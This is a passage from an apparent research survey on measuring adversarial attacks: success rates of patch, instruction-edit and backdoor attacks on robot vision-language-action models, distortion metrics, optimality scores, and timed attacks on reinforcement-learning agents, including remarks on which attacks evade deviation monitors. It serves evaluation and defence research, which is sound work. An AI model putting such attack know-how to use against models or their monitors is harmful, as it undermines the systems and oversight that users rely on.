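Two studies of UADA disagree by far more than sampling error allows. In both, the researchers made a patch using a collection of real robot pictures and the general version of OpenVLA, then tested it on the four LIBERO versions with 500 rollouts per suite. The 2024 study recorded a 100 percent failure rate on every suite. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, recorded much lower rates for the same variant of UADA:

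| Failure rate | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA, 2024 study | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UADA, VLA-Hijack study | 29.4% | 36.2% | 28.4% | 49.4% |
| No attack, VLA-Hijack study | 16.0% | 16.8% | 24.2% | 45.2% |

Sampling error in the lower rates is only about four points. The patch's position, the settings used to make it, and luck in the search could all contribute to the gap, and a confidence interval based on rollouts doesn't account for any of them.

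Fu and colleagues also made four patches with their own method, VLA-Hijack, each using a different source model. The patches produced average failure rates of 57.0, 64.4, 53.0 and 61.0 percent on 11 other models. Treating each patch as one observation gives a 95 percent interval of about 51 to 67 percent for the method's average. Treating all 22,000 rollouts as independent would give an interval just over one point wide. Some of the variation between patches comes from the source models rather than from chance, but a user of the method would face it too.

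### Stronger and newer robot models

Besides lowering the budget, researchers can distinguish between attacks with saturated success rates by testing them on a model that is harder to fool. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) does this with three patch attacks. It introduces EDPA, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the image, and compares it with UADA and UPA. UPA comes from the 2024 study and disturbs the arm's direction of movement.

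The researchers first attacked the original OpenVLA. They then fine-tuned its image encoder, the part that turns pictures into internal representations, so that it would treat pictures with EDPA patches like clean ones. The table shows the failure rate before and after this adversarial fine-tuning.

| Suite | No attack | UADA | UPA | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% → 17.9% | 98.9% → 65.4% | 99.1% → 46.6% | 100% → 39.4% |
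| Object | 12.0% → 17.3% | 92.5% → 58.8% | 92.1% → 43.9% | 100% → 58.6% |
| Goal | 26.9% → 22.8% | 98.6% → 91.6% | 98.9% → 68.3% | 100% → 73.9% |
| Long | 48.1% → 49.0% | 99.6% → 97.4% | 99.6% → 86.7% | 100% → 91.2% |

UADA and UPA both averaged 97.4 percent against the original model. After fine-tuning, UADA averaged 78.3 percent and UPA averaged 61.4 percent, a difference of about 17 points.

EDPA had the highest rate on every suite before fine-tuning, but afterward UADA overtook it on three suites and tied with it on Object. This test is harsher for EDPA than for the other attacks because the encoder was trained on EDPA's patches, so the new ranking may not hold for other defences.

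Testing on a different model can also distinguish attacks that have the same success rate. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the three attacks from the 2024 study on OpenVLA and on SpatialVLA, which better represents three-dimensional space. The third attack, TMA, is designed to make the arm carry out movements the attacker chose.

| Average failure rate | UADA | UPA | TMA |
|---|---|---|---|
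| OpenVLA | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| SpatialVLA | 39.5% | 43.6% | 54.7% |

UADA and TMA tie on OpenVLA but are 15 points apart on SpatialVLA, where UPA also moves slightly ahead of UADA. Some of the SpatialVLA failures would probably have happened without an attack. In the same study, backdoored versions of SpatialVLA failed 39 to 43 percent of the time when the backdoor wasn't triggered. The ordinary version must fail less often than that on at least some tasks, since it failed only 16 percent of Object rollouts under UADA.

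VLA-Hijack and UADA also tie at 100 percent on the source model, the version of OpenVLA that Fu and colleagues used to make the patches. On 11 other models, the average failure rate is 61.6 percent under VLA-Hijack and 37.5 percent under UADA, compared with 12.7 percent without an attack. VLA-Hijack reached 100 percent on the source model within 30 of its 500 optimisation steps, so a researcher who watched only that model would have seen no reason to continue, but the failure rate it caused on other models kept rising long after that.

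OpenVLA is now a weak model to test attacks on. It completes 76.5 percent of LIBERO rollouts without an attack, while *Failing Forward* (2026) reports 96.9 percent for a newer model, π0.5, and 98.4 percent for an improved version of it. EDPA does not saturate against the newer models that Xu and colleagues tested. The failure rates it causes range from 40 to 86 percent on OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, and from 30 to 71 percent on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Both models have an extra camera on the robot's wrist, which may help them resist a patch.

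Clean success rates are now also reaching 100 percent. One model in *RoboSeed* completed all 500 clean rollouts on the Object suite, so its attack success rate needs no correction for clean failures.

### Lower success rates in 2026

Several attacks from 2026 have success rates well below 100 percent, so the rates can be used to compare them. Comparisons still require caution because the studies define success differently and some use few episodes.

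In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) made small edits to the written instruction and left the camera image unchanged. Average task success across six robot models fell from 93.9 to 73.3 percent. They define ASR as the drop in success, so they report 20.6 percent. Most other robot studies define it as the failure rate under attack, which would be 26.7 percent for the same data.

The effect varied widely. On the Object suite, the edits had no effect on the success rate of GR00T-N1.5, which completed every episode. On the Goal suite, the success rate of DeepThinkVLA fell from 100 to 33.3 percent. But each result comes from only 15 episodes, five runs of each of three tasks. Ten failures out of 15 give a 95 percent confidence interval of 42 to 85 percent for the failure rate, and zero out of 15 is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 18 percent.

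SABER also scored 16.7 percent, against 14.5 percent for a rival attacker based on GPT-5 mini. The 16.7 percent matches SABER's result against π0.5, which covered 60 episodes, so the lead equals little more than one episode. The difference in edit size is clearer, since SABER changed 76 characters on average and the rival changed 169.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a textured sphere with a radius of 3 centimetres in the robot's workspace. They tested two models, π0 and RDT, on 13 simulated tasks. The "Easy" scenes had a clean tabletop, while the "Hard" ones had random lighting, varied materials and irrelevant objects. The sphere reduced the average success rate by 31 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model and the scenes.

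In the Hard scenes, the models completed about a third of tasks without the sphere and only about 2 percent with it, a drop of 31 points for RDT and 34 for π0. The task-failure ASR would look saturated at 98 percent, partly because it would also count the roughly two-thirds of tasks that the models failed without the sphere. The drops are close to the largest possible, so the Easy scenes leave more room to measure the advantage of a stronger attack.

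The 2026 study of partially observed patches by Wang and colleagues weakened the attacker by showing it only the first 10 to 40 frames of an episode. The attacker then had to design a patch for the rest. With 30 frames, UADA, UPA and TMA caused average failure rates of 55 to 59 percent on OpenVLA, while the study's new method reached 81 percent. With 1,000 rollouts per suite, sampling error is far too small to explain this gap.

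Some of the lower rates are hard to reconcile with other studies. With ten frames, the failure rate under UADA on the Long suite was 12.0 percent, but OpenVLA fails 46 to 48 percent of those tasks without an attack in the 2024 study and in the tests by Xu and colleagues. If these figures were comparable, the patch would have made the robot fail much less often. It is more likely that the set-up differed or that the researchers counted different episodes, so these rates are safer to compare within the study than with rates from other studies.

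Attacks on physical robots have also produced lower rates. In the 2024 study, UADA reached an ASR of just over 43 percent in 100 trials on a real arm. Li and colleagues found that π0-fast, a faster-training relative of π0, failed in 42.5 percent of 200 real trials under TMA. Their backdoored versions of the same model failed 40 percent of the time without a trigger, so much of TMA's apparent success could be ordinary failure. The sphere's effect is easier to see because Yang and colleagues measured task success on a real two-armed robot with and without it. Average success fell from 60 to 28 percent for π0 and from 43 to 18 percent for RDT.

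## Comparing attacks by success at each distortion size

When two attacks both succeed on every attempt, researchers can still compare how much distortion each one needs. They have done this in four ways: holding the success rate fixed, averaging the distortion, choosing budgets at which the attacks sometimes fail, and comparing whole success-distortion curves, which plot ASR against the budget. They developed and tested these methods on classifiers of images and tabular data, not on agents. The methods carry over most directly to a single time step, where a policy that picks one of several actions works like a classifier.

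An invented example shows how the methods can give different results. Two attacks perturb the same five inputs, and each number is the smallest distortion at which the attack succeeds on that input.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Attack B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Without a distortion budget, both attacks have a success rate of 100 percent. At ε = 0.4, B succeeds on four of the five inputs and A on none. At ε = 1, A succeeds on all five and B still on four. Which attack ranks higher therefore depends on which of these budgets is tested.

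### Holding the success rate fixed

A researcher can choose a target success rate and ask how large a budget each attack needs to reach it. To reach 80 percent, A needs a budget of 0.8 and B needs 0.4. To reach 100 percent, A needs 0.9 and B needs 2.0. Which attack is better therefore depends on the target, just as it depends on the budget in a fixed-budget comparison.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared FGSM with DeepFool on four small networks at a target success rate of 90 percent. FGSM needed about 3.5 to 5 times as much distortion as DeepFool under the L2 norm, but only about 2 to 3 times as much under L∞, the norm FGSM was designed for.

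In this comparison, FGSM applied the same ε to every image, while DeepFool found a separate distance for each one. In the five-input example, B has an 80 percent success rate at a fixed budget of 0.4. The four inputs it succeeds on need an average distortion of only 0.25, but if B used the whole budget every time, its average would be 0.4. Some of FGSM's extra distortion probably came from using a fixed ε. However, the 90 percent target favoured FGSM because it did not have to succeed on the hardest tenth of the images.

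A target success rate can also help researchers choose a budget. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that earlier work on robust decision trees seems to have picked budgets arbitrarily for each dataset. The paper instead looks for the budget ε that produces a chosen success rate, measured as the relative drop in accuracy.

*TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, looks for the distortion budget at which each attack's success rate stops rising. This budget varies with the model and dataset, so the benchmark uses the most common value for each attack, which is 0.3 for FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD, and 1 for DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and random noise. It then compares how noticeable the perturbations are. But two attacks can level off at different success rates, so they may not be equally successful at these budgets.

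### Mean and median distance

Attacks can be compared by their average distance without choosing a target or a budget. In the example, the mean distance is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, and the median is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. B is lower on both, but its lower mean depends on a single input. If B needed 3.0 on the last input instead of 2.0, its mean would rise to 0.8, above A's, while its median would stay at 0.3. As Cinà and colleagues point out, the median is the budget at which half of the attempts succeed. It is therefore one point on the curve and doesn't depend on how difficult the harder half of the inputs is.

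A failed attempt has no distance to include in the mean. Researchers often leave failures out, which can make an attack look better because it failed. If B failed on the last input, its mean distance over successful attempts would drop from 0.6 to 0.25.

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, averaged only over successful attacks. They attacked neural networks that classify credit and loan records, using 250 test records from each of four datasets. They reasoned that a loan officer would check an applicant's income more carefully than less relevant details. Their attack, LowProFool, therefore minimises a distance that weights changes to each feature by how strongly that feature correlates with the outcome.

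The first number in each cell is for LowProFool and the second is for DeepFool.

| Dataset | Success rate | Mean L2 distance | Weighted mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 86% / 99.6% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% / 99.6% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

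Each attack does better on the measure it was designed to minimise. On all four datasets, DeepFool has the smaller mean distance and LowProFool has the smaller weighted mean.

LowProFool's averages leave out the 3 to 14 percent of records on which it failed, which were probably harder than average. But leaving them out is unlikely to explain its lead on the weighted measure. The lead would disappear only if the failed records needed roughly 9 to 17 times the average weighted distance of the successful ones. FGSM never succeeded on two of the datasets, so it has no average for them.

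*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) tested five attacks and found that none had both the highest success rate and the least noticeable perturbations. On a breast cancer dataset, success rates were so close to saturation that there were too few failed attacks to compare successful and unsuccessful perturbations fairly.

### Budgets at quantiles of the distances

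Researchers comparing success rates can choose budgets at which the attacks sometimes fail. One way is to run a minimum-norm attack first and set the budgets at quantiles of its distances. The 0.2 quantile, for example, is the distance within which that attack succeeds on 20 percent of inputs.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) used this method to test their MarginAttack in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*. MarginAttack alternates between stepping towards the decision boundary and moving along it to reduce the distortion. They chose four budgets close to the 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 quantiles of MarginAttack's own distances. The table gives the success rates on a network that classifies handwritten digits.

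| L2 budget | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, 10 search steps | MarginAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 17.4% | 24.9% | 25.7% |
| 1.41 | 44.9% | 63.2% | 66.3% |
| 1.73 | 69.9% | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| 2.00 | 84.7% | 95.4% | 97.1% |

Without a distortion budget, MarginAttack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner would all succeed almost every time. At a budget of 1.41, MarginAttack's success rate is 21 percentage points higher than DeepFool's and 3 points higher than Carlini-Wagner's. Both gaps shrink at the largest budget, where MarginAttack's success rate approaches 100 percent.

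The same method works for fixed-budget attacks, which don't produce a minimum distance to average. MarginAttack and PGD were almost equally strong on the digits, with MarginAttack ahead by 0.3 to 1 point at four L∞ budgets. FGSM was much weaker, succeeding 35 percent of the time at the largest budget, compared with 92 percent for the other two.

The comparison can depend on which attack is used to set the budgets. In the five-input example, the four quantiles of A's distances are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. At these budgets, A's success rate rises from 20 to 80 percent while B's stays at 80. The quantiles of B's distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and A never succeeds at these budgets. B wins or ties at all eight budgets. A leads at every budget from 0.9 up to 2.0, but neither set of quantiles includes a budget that large.

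### Using the whole curve

Researchers can report the entire curve of success rate against distortion size instead of choosing a few budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this for comparing classifiers, so that conclusions would depend less on the choice of budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) makes a similar argument for comparing attacks, because an attack can do well at one budget and badly at others.

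*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that there is no limit on how many times two curves can cross. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers, both perfectly accurate without an attack, such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. The proof does not show how often real classifiers behave this way. The paper also gives two linear classifiers whose curves cross under the L2 norm but not under L∞.

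When curves cross, attacks can still be ranked by a summary of each curve, such as the area under the robustness-perturbation curve, which is one minus the success-distortion curve. A smaller area means a stronger attack, because accuracy falls at smaller budgets.

The area is closely related to the mean distance. An input that needs distance d remains correctly classified at every budget below d, so it contributes a strip of length d to the area. If the researcher measures the area only up to a limit ε₀, the strip can't be longer than ε₀. For N inputs,

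area up to ε₀ = (1/N) × the sum of min(dᵢ, ε₀)

The area is therefore the mean distance, with each distance capped at ε₀. Inputs that the model misclassifies without an attack have a distance of zero. Failed attempts count as ε₀, so an attack can't improve its score by failing, although it can when researchers average only over successes.

### AttackBench's optimality score

Cinà and colleagues turn this area into a score for their benchmark. They first combine all the attacks into one "best" attack by taking the smallest distance that any of them found for each input. They then set ε₀ to the smallest budget at which the best attack leaves no input correctly classified. Writing ρ₀ for the model's clean accuracy,

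optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area for the best attack)

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the best attack on every input scores 1. The formula in the original paper has ρ(ε₀) where the text makes clear it should have ρ₀, the clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues give the corrected formula.

In the five-input example, the best attack needs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, so ε₀ is 0.9. If the model is perfectly accurate without an attack, the results are:

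| | Area up to 0.9 | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.52 = 0.38 |
| Attack B | 0.38 | 0.52 / 0.52 = 1.00 |
| Best attack | 0.38 | 1.00 |

B gets a perfect score even though it needs more than twice A's distortion on the last input. The area only covers distortions up to 0.9, so B's distance of 2.0 counts as 0.9. B would still score 1.00 if it failed on that input. Researchers therefore need to report the success rate without a budget as well as the optimality score.

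The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. Suppose a third attack needs distortions of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. The limit ε₀ then falls to 0.3, B's score falls from 1.00 to 0.43, and A's falls to zero, although A and B have not changed.

Cinà and colleagues applied the score to attacks on five networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and four for ImageNet. For each dataset, they averaged each attack's optimality over the networks. The table shows the ImageNet results for four attacks that minimise the L0 norm.

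| Attack | ASR without a budget | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 100% | 99.8% |
| VFGA | 63.6% | 71.2% |
| PDPGD | 100% | 53.6% |
| PGD-L0 | 100% | 39.2% |

Three of the attacks have a 100 percent success rate, but their optimality ranges from 39.2 to 99.8 percent. VFGA fails on more than a third of the images but has a higher optimality than two of the attacks that never fail, because it finds smaller perturbations where it succeeds. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero and PDPGD both succeeded on every image, with optimality scores of 99.2 and 14.5 percent respectively.

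Optimality scores also helped identify weak implementations. The original code for an L1 version of APGD succeeded on 100 percent of CIFAR-10 images and had an optimality score of 90.9 percent. The version in another library succeeded on 98.8 percent of the images, but its optimality score was 25.6 percent. The library version restarted the attack five times instead of once at each budget, so it used up its permitted passes before it could try smaller budgets.

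Benchmark results from Cinà and colleagues support the concern about the 90 percent comparison between FGSM and DeepFool. They searched for FGSM's smallest successful budget on each image. On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm, FGSM's optimality was 62.9 percent, compared with 46.8 percent for DeepFool, which reverses the order that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. The benchmark used different networks, most of them with defences, so the per-image search may not be the only reason for the reversal.

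### Ranking 30 defences

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this work from single attacks to combinations of attacks, which they used to rank defences. They tested 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet under the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms, with 1,000 images for each network and norm.

An algorithm chose which minimum-norm attacks to combine and how many passes to give each one. It repeatedly made the change that most improved optimality per extra pass, until the total reached 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. The researchers built the combinations using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13.

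They compared the results with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that normally runs at one budget. To estimate AutoAttack's whole curve, they ran it at ten budgets for each network and drew straight lines between the results. The comparison covers only three norms because AutoAttack doesn't cover L0. The measure is the number of test networks, out of 13, on which the 12,000-pass combination matched or beat AutoAttack.

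| Norm | By optimality over the whole curve | By accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The largest difference at a usual budget was under L2 on one ImageNet network, where AutoAttack left 20.3 percent of images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5 percent. Evaluating that network with AutoAttack would have overestimated its robustness by almost five points. At the usual L∞ budget, AutoAttack was stronger than the combination by 0.2 points on average.

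The optimality scores are also close to 100 percent. On the 13 test networks, AutoAttack scores between 93.7 and 99.99 percent, and the largest combination scores between 98.1 and 99.95 percent. Some of the differences are only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so errors from linear interpolation between AutoAttack's results could change which scores higher.

One likely reason for the bunching is that the hardest image sets the limit ε₀. If ε₀ is ten times the average distance, an attack that needs 10 percent more distortion than the best attack on every image still scores about 99 percent. Doing badly on a very hard input can also raise an attack's score. In the five-input example, if A needed 1.9 on the last input instead of 0.9, it would be a worse attack, but ε₀ would rise to 1.9 and A's optimality would double from 0.38 to 0.76.

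Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets, and the order changed with the budget. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two.

The Defense Optimality Index ranks defences without a fixed distortion budget. It compares each defence with an ideal one, built by taking, for each image, the largest distance that any defence in the pool forces the attacks to use. A defence's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal defence's curve.

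A defence that is far more accurate than another at the usual budget can still score lower on the index. Under L2 at ε = 0.5, two CIFAR-10 defences, labelled C19 and C9, had accuracies of 71.1 and 58.9 percent against AutoAttack. But C9 loses accuracy more slowly at larger budgets, and its index is 60.4 percent, compared with 59.5 for C19.

Rankings still depend on the choice of norm. C6, a defence trained against L∞ perturbations, ranked first of 20 under L∞ but 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. C8, trained against L1 perturbations, ranked first under L1 but 16th under L∞.

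Like the attack score, the index also depends on which defences are in the pool, and all the attacks are white-box methods that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients.

### A success rate that barely changes with the budget

A curve can also reveal a problem with how a study counts success. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on seven image models with four medical datasets, at five L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. In the black-box tests, they computed perturbations on one model and applied them to another of the same family. The table gives the lowest and highest average success rates over the five budgets.

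| Models | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 93.1% to 94.1% | 75.5% to 79.0% |
| Vision transformers | 99.5% to 100% | 91.4% to 92.8% |

The budget grew 16-fold, but none of the four average rates varied by more than 3.5 points. Across all 3,500 combinations of dataset, model, attack and budget, the correlation between ASR and L2 distortion was only 0.03. Curl and colleagues conclude that success and distortion measure different things and that researchers should report both.

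That recommendation is sound, but the flat rates may have a simpler explanation. The researchers used models trained to classify ordinary photographs and did not train them further on medical images. They also counted every image misclassified after the attack as a success, including any that the model would have misclassified anyway. A model that guesses at random among seven equally common skin conditions is wrong 86 percent of the time without an attack.

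Saturation could explain the white-box results, if even the smallest budget was enough to fool almost every model. It is less convincing for the black-box results on convolutional networks, where about a fifth of the attacks still failed at the largest budget. The study doesn't give the models' error rates on unperturbed images, which would help separate the two explanations.

The usual correction is to count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) does. The success rate must then be zero when the distortion budget is zero. The random-noise runs in the ADVLA robot experiments provided a similar check.

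### The case for a single budget

Many researchers still report success at one budget, with good reason. A budget defines what the attacker can do, so others can test a claim that a defence withstands changes of up to 8/255. The defence's behaviour at 64/255 may be irrelevant if anyone looking at the image would notice changes that large.

Testing a single budget also takes less computation. In the experiments by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used between 183 and 7,566 passes per image at its usual budgets, while the strongest combination of minimum-norm attacks used up to 12,000. AutoAttack needed the fewest passes on weak defences, where the result was clearest, so it saved the most computation there.

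Fixed budgets also allow reproducible comparisons between attacks and models, as Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) note in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. For example, Zhang and colleagues entered MarginAttack in a public challenge to fool a defended network within an L∞ budget of 0.3. It succeeded on 11.16 percent of images, just behind the leading attack's 11.21 percent. Everyone used the same network and budget, so the results could be compared without adjustment.

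Supporters of curves reply that a budget is a useful threat model only if it was chosen for a reason, and that many budgets are conventions. The rankings of the 30 defences show how much can depend on the choice of budget. A curve also includes the result at any single budget, so a researcher can report both by marking the chosen budget on the curve.

The difference in computation is smaller than it looks. One run of a minimum-norm attack covers every budget, while a fixed-budget attack has to run again for each one. Researchers can also stop early when a defence is clearly weak, because more passes can only reduce the distances the attacks find, and so can only lower the defence's measured curve. Scionis and colleagues show a case where one defence's curve after 4,000 passes was already below another's after 12,000, so they could reject the weaker defence without running the remaining 8,000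 passes.

The curve does not always give the most accurate result at a single budget. AutoAttack's small advantage at its usual L∞ budgets suggests that researchers should still use a strong fixed-budget attack when testing a claim about a defence at one budget. The area under a curve can also give too much weight to irrelevant budgets. If only changes below 0.4 matter in the five-input example, A is useless to the attacker, but its optimality is still 0.38.

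Two perturbations can have the same L1 norm and similar success rates even though one makes a few large changes and the other makes many small ones, so neither a single budget nor a curve fully describes a perturbation. Shirian and colleagues kept the total L1 budget fixed and limited how much an attack could change any one colour value of a pixel. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, with limits of at most 32/255, the attacks kept a median of 97 percent of their original success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80 percent.

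## Measuring distortion and damage over a whole episode

An attack on a single input has one distortion value once the researcher has chosen a norm. An attack on an episode has a distortion value at every step, so researchers must combine these values before they can say which of two attacks made the smaller change. An attack that changes the agent's actions also changes what the agent observes next, so two attacks soon perturb different observations, a problem that doesn't arise with images.

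### Combining distortions across steps

Suppose two attacks each run for a 100-step episode. Attack A perturbs every step with an L2 distortion of 0.2, while Attack B perturbs only ten steps, with an L2 distortion of 1.0 each.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distortion at any step | 0.2 | 1.0 | A |
| Average over perturbed steps | 0.2 | 1.0 | A |
| L2 norm of the whole episode | 2.0 | 3.2 | A |
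| Average over all steps | 0.2 | 0.1 | B |
| Sum over the episode | 20 | 10 | B |
| Number of perturbed steps | 100 | 10 | B |

Each attack makes the smaller change on three of the six measures. The same thing happens with pixels, where the L0, L2 and L∞ norms can rank two perturbations differently. Writing δ_t for the perturbation at step t, most of these measures belong to one family:

episode distortion = (Σ_t ‖δ_t‖^q)^(1/q)

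With q = 1 this is the sum, with q = 2 it is the L2 norm of the whole episode, and as q grows it approaches the largest distortion at any step. In the example, attack A has the larger distortion when q is below about 1.43, and attack B does when q is above that. Measuring distortion over an episode therefore requires two norms, one within each step and one across steps.

The best measure depends on how a defender might detect the attack. A monitor that checks each observation separately is most likely to catch the attack with the largest single distortion, while one that adds up small deviations over time is more likely to catch the attack with the largest total.

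Even the number of perturbed steps can be ambiguous. A Pong agent usually receives the last four frames together as one observation, so an attacker who alters one frame affects four consecutive observations. If the change has an L2 norm of 0.5, the total distortion is 0.5 when summed over frames and 2.0 when summed over observations.

### How often the attacker acts

In the Pong cases from Li and colleagues, two attackers had the same success rate and similar returns, even though one perturbed 56 percent of the steps and the other 15 percent.

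Lin and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that an attacker can save many perturbations by choosing when to act. Their strategically timed attack computes how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

The attacker perturbs the observation only if c(s), the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities, is above a threshold. For a DQN, a softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities. If a Pong agent gives its best action a probability of 0.95 and its worst 0.01, c is 0.94, and the choice probably matters. If all six probabilities are between 0.16 and 0.18, c is at most 0.02 and the attacker waits. On Atari games, this attack did as much damage as attacking at every step while perturbing about a quarter as many steps.

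Perturbing only a quarter of the steps can reduce the total distortion by much less than three quarters, however. When the agent strongly prefers an action, that action also tends to be harder to change, because the distance to the decision boundary grows with the gap between Q-values. Suppose that 25 steps of an episode each need a distortion of 0.25 and the other 75 each need only 0.01. A minimum-norm attack on every step has a total distortion of 7.0, and an attack on only the 25 important steps has a total of 6.25. The timed attack perturbs 75 percent fewer steps but reduces the total distortion by only 11 percent.

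Li and colleagues note that some attackers use the opposite rule and, to stay hidden, act only when the Q-values are close together. Small perturbations are enough to change the agent's action at those steps, but the agent also loses little by taking a different one.

In He and colleagues' Breakout experiments, timed attacks didn't always match constant ones. The table gives the range of average returns across four agents, which scored 356 to 427 without an attack. Skip perturbs only when the estimated future reward is above a threshold, and S-T compares the agent's best and worst actions.

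| Attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM at every step | 34 to 41 | 118 to 130 |
| Skip | 31 to 39 | 88 to 95 |
| S-T | 44 to 58 | 68 to 70 |

S-T does less damage than FGSM against all four agents with white-box access, but more in the black-box test. Timing alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, since perturbing fewer steps would not normally hurt the agent more. The attacks probably also differ in how they compute their perturbations. He et al. report these returns without the matching attack frequencies, so readers can't tell how many perturbations the timed attacks saved.

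An attacker can also learn when to attack. Li and colleagues trained a second DQN that observes the game and chooses between attacking and doing nothing. The timing it learned was often specific to one game. An attacker trained and tested on Pong scored 0.98 on the combined measure described below, but one trained on Seaquest scored only 0.04 on Pong.

### Scores that combine damage and stealth

Li and colleagues put success, frequency and damage into a single score. For Pong, where returns run from −21 to +21, it is

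score = α × (step-level ASR − attack frequency) + (1 − α) × (21 − return) / 42

They set the weight α to 0.5. The attacker that perturbed 56 percent of the steps scores 0.58, the one that perturbed 15 percent scores 0.78, and the one that perturbed 4 percent, which did slightly more damage, scores 0.86. This ranking holds for every α above about 0.04, and the attacker at 4 percent comes first at any α.

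The weight α matters much more when one attack is stealthy and the other is destructive. An attack that perturbs every step, changes every action and makes the agent lose 21–0 scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An attack that changes a single action in a long game that the agent wins 21–0 also scores almost exactly 0.5. If α were 0.6, the harmless attack would score about 0.6 and the destructive one 0.4.

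The score also leaves out distortion. With learned timing, PGD scored 0.98 in Pong and Carlini-Wagner scored 0.15. In Li and colleagues' example frames, Carlini-Wagner's perturbation is the least visible, but the score doesn't reflect this. They also trained their attacker to maximise the same score they used to evaluate it, which gives it an advantage over the older timing rules, the best of which reached 0.87 in Pong.

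Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, combined damage and stealth for a different kind of tampering. A reward machine is a set of states and transitions that tracks an agent's progress through a task, such as finding two keys and opening two doors. It moves from one state to the next when it receives reports of events in the environment. Nodari's attacker hides some of these reports. The tampering rate T is the share of reports that the attacker alters, and F is the share of episodes in which the agent fails:

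impact score = α√F / (T + α)

Nodari set α to 0.5 by arbitrarily assuming that altering 20 percent of the reports gives the defender a 50 percent chance of detecting the attack. Squaring the score makes the assumption easier to see:

score² = F × (α / (T + α))²

The second factor acts as the chance of escaping detection. With α = 0.5, it is 51 percent when T is 20 percent, as intended. But it is still 11 percent when T is 100 percent, which implies that a defender would miss one in nine attacks that altered every report.

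The table shows Nodari's results for the two-key task. The attack hides the reports that would trigger one particular transition, either every time they occur or only the first time. Some agents were trained with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning.

| Agents | Reports hidden | Tampering rate | Failure rate | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard agent | every time | 63.9% | 100% | 0.439 |
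| One standard agent | first time only | 0.2% | 66.4% | 0.812 |
| Ten reward-shaped agents | every time | 85.9% | 57.3% | 0.279 |
| Ten reward-shaped agents | first time only | 0.8% | 4.3% | 0.205 |

For the standard agent, the brief attack scores higher unless α is above about 2.8, which would mean a detection chance of only 13 percent when the attacker alters 20 percent of the reports. The ranking for the reward-shaped agents is much less certain. It reverses if α falls below about 0.31, which corresponds to a detection chance of 63 percent instead of 50. The experiments give no reason to prefer either figure, so the scores don't show which attack is better. The tampering and failure rates are more useful on their own, because readers can apply whatever detection risk they think is realistic.

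### Each attack creates its own episodes

Even when researchers agree on a distortion measure, comparing attacks by their average distortion over live episodes can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent receives two kinds of observation, one easy to attack and one hard, and attack B needs 10 percent less distortion than attack A on both.

| | Distortion on easy observations | Distortion on hard observations | Share of easy observations in its episodes | Average distortion |
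|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.32 |
| Attack B | 0.18 | 0.72 | 40% | 0.50 |

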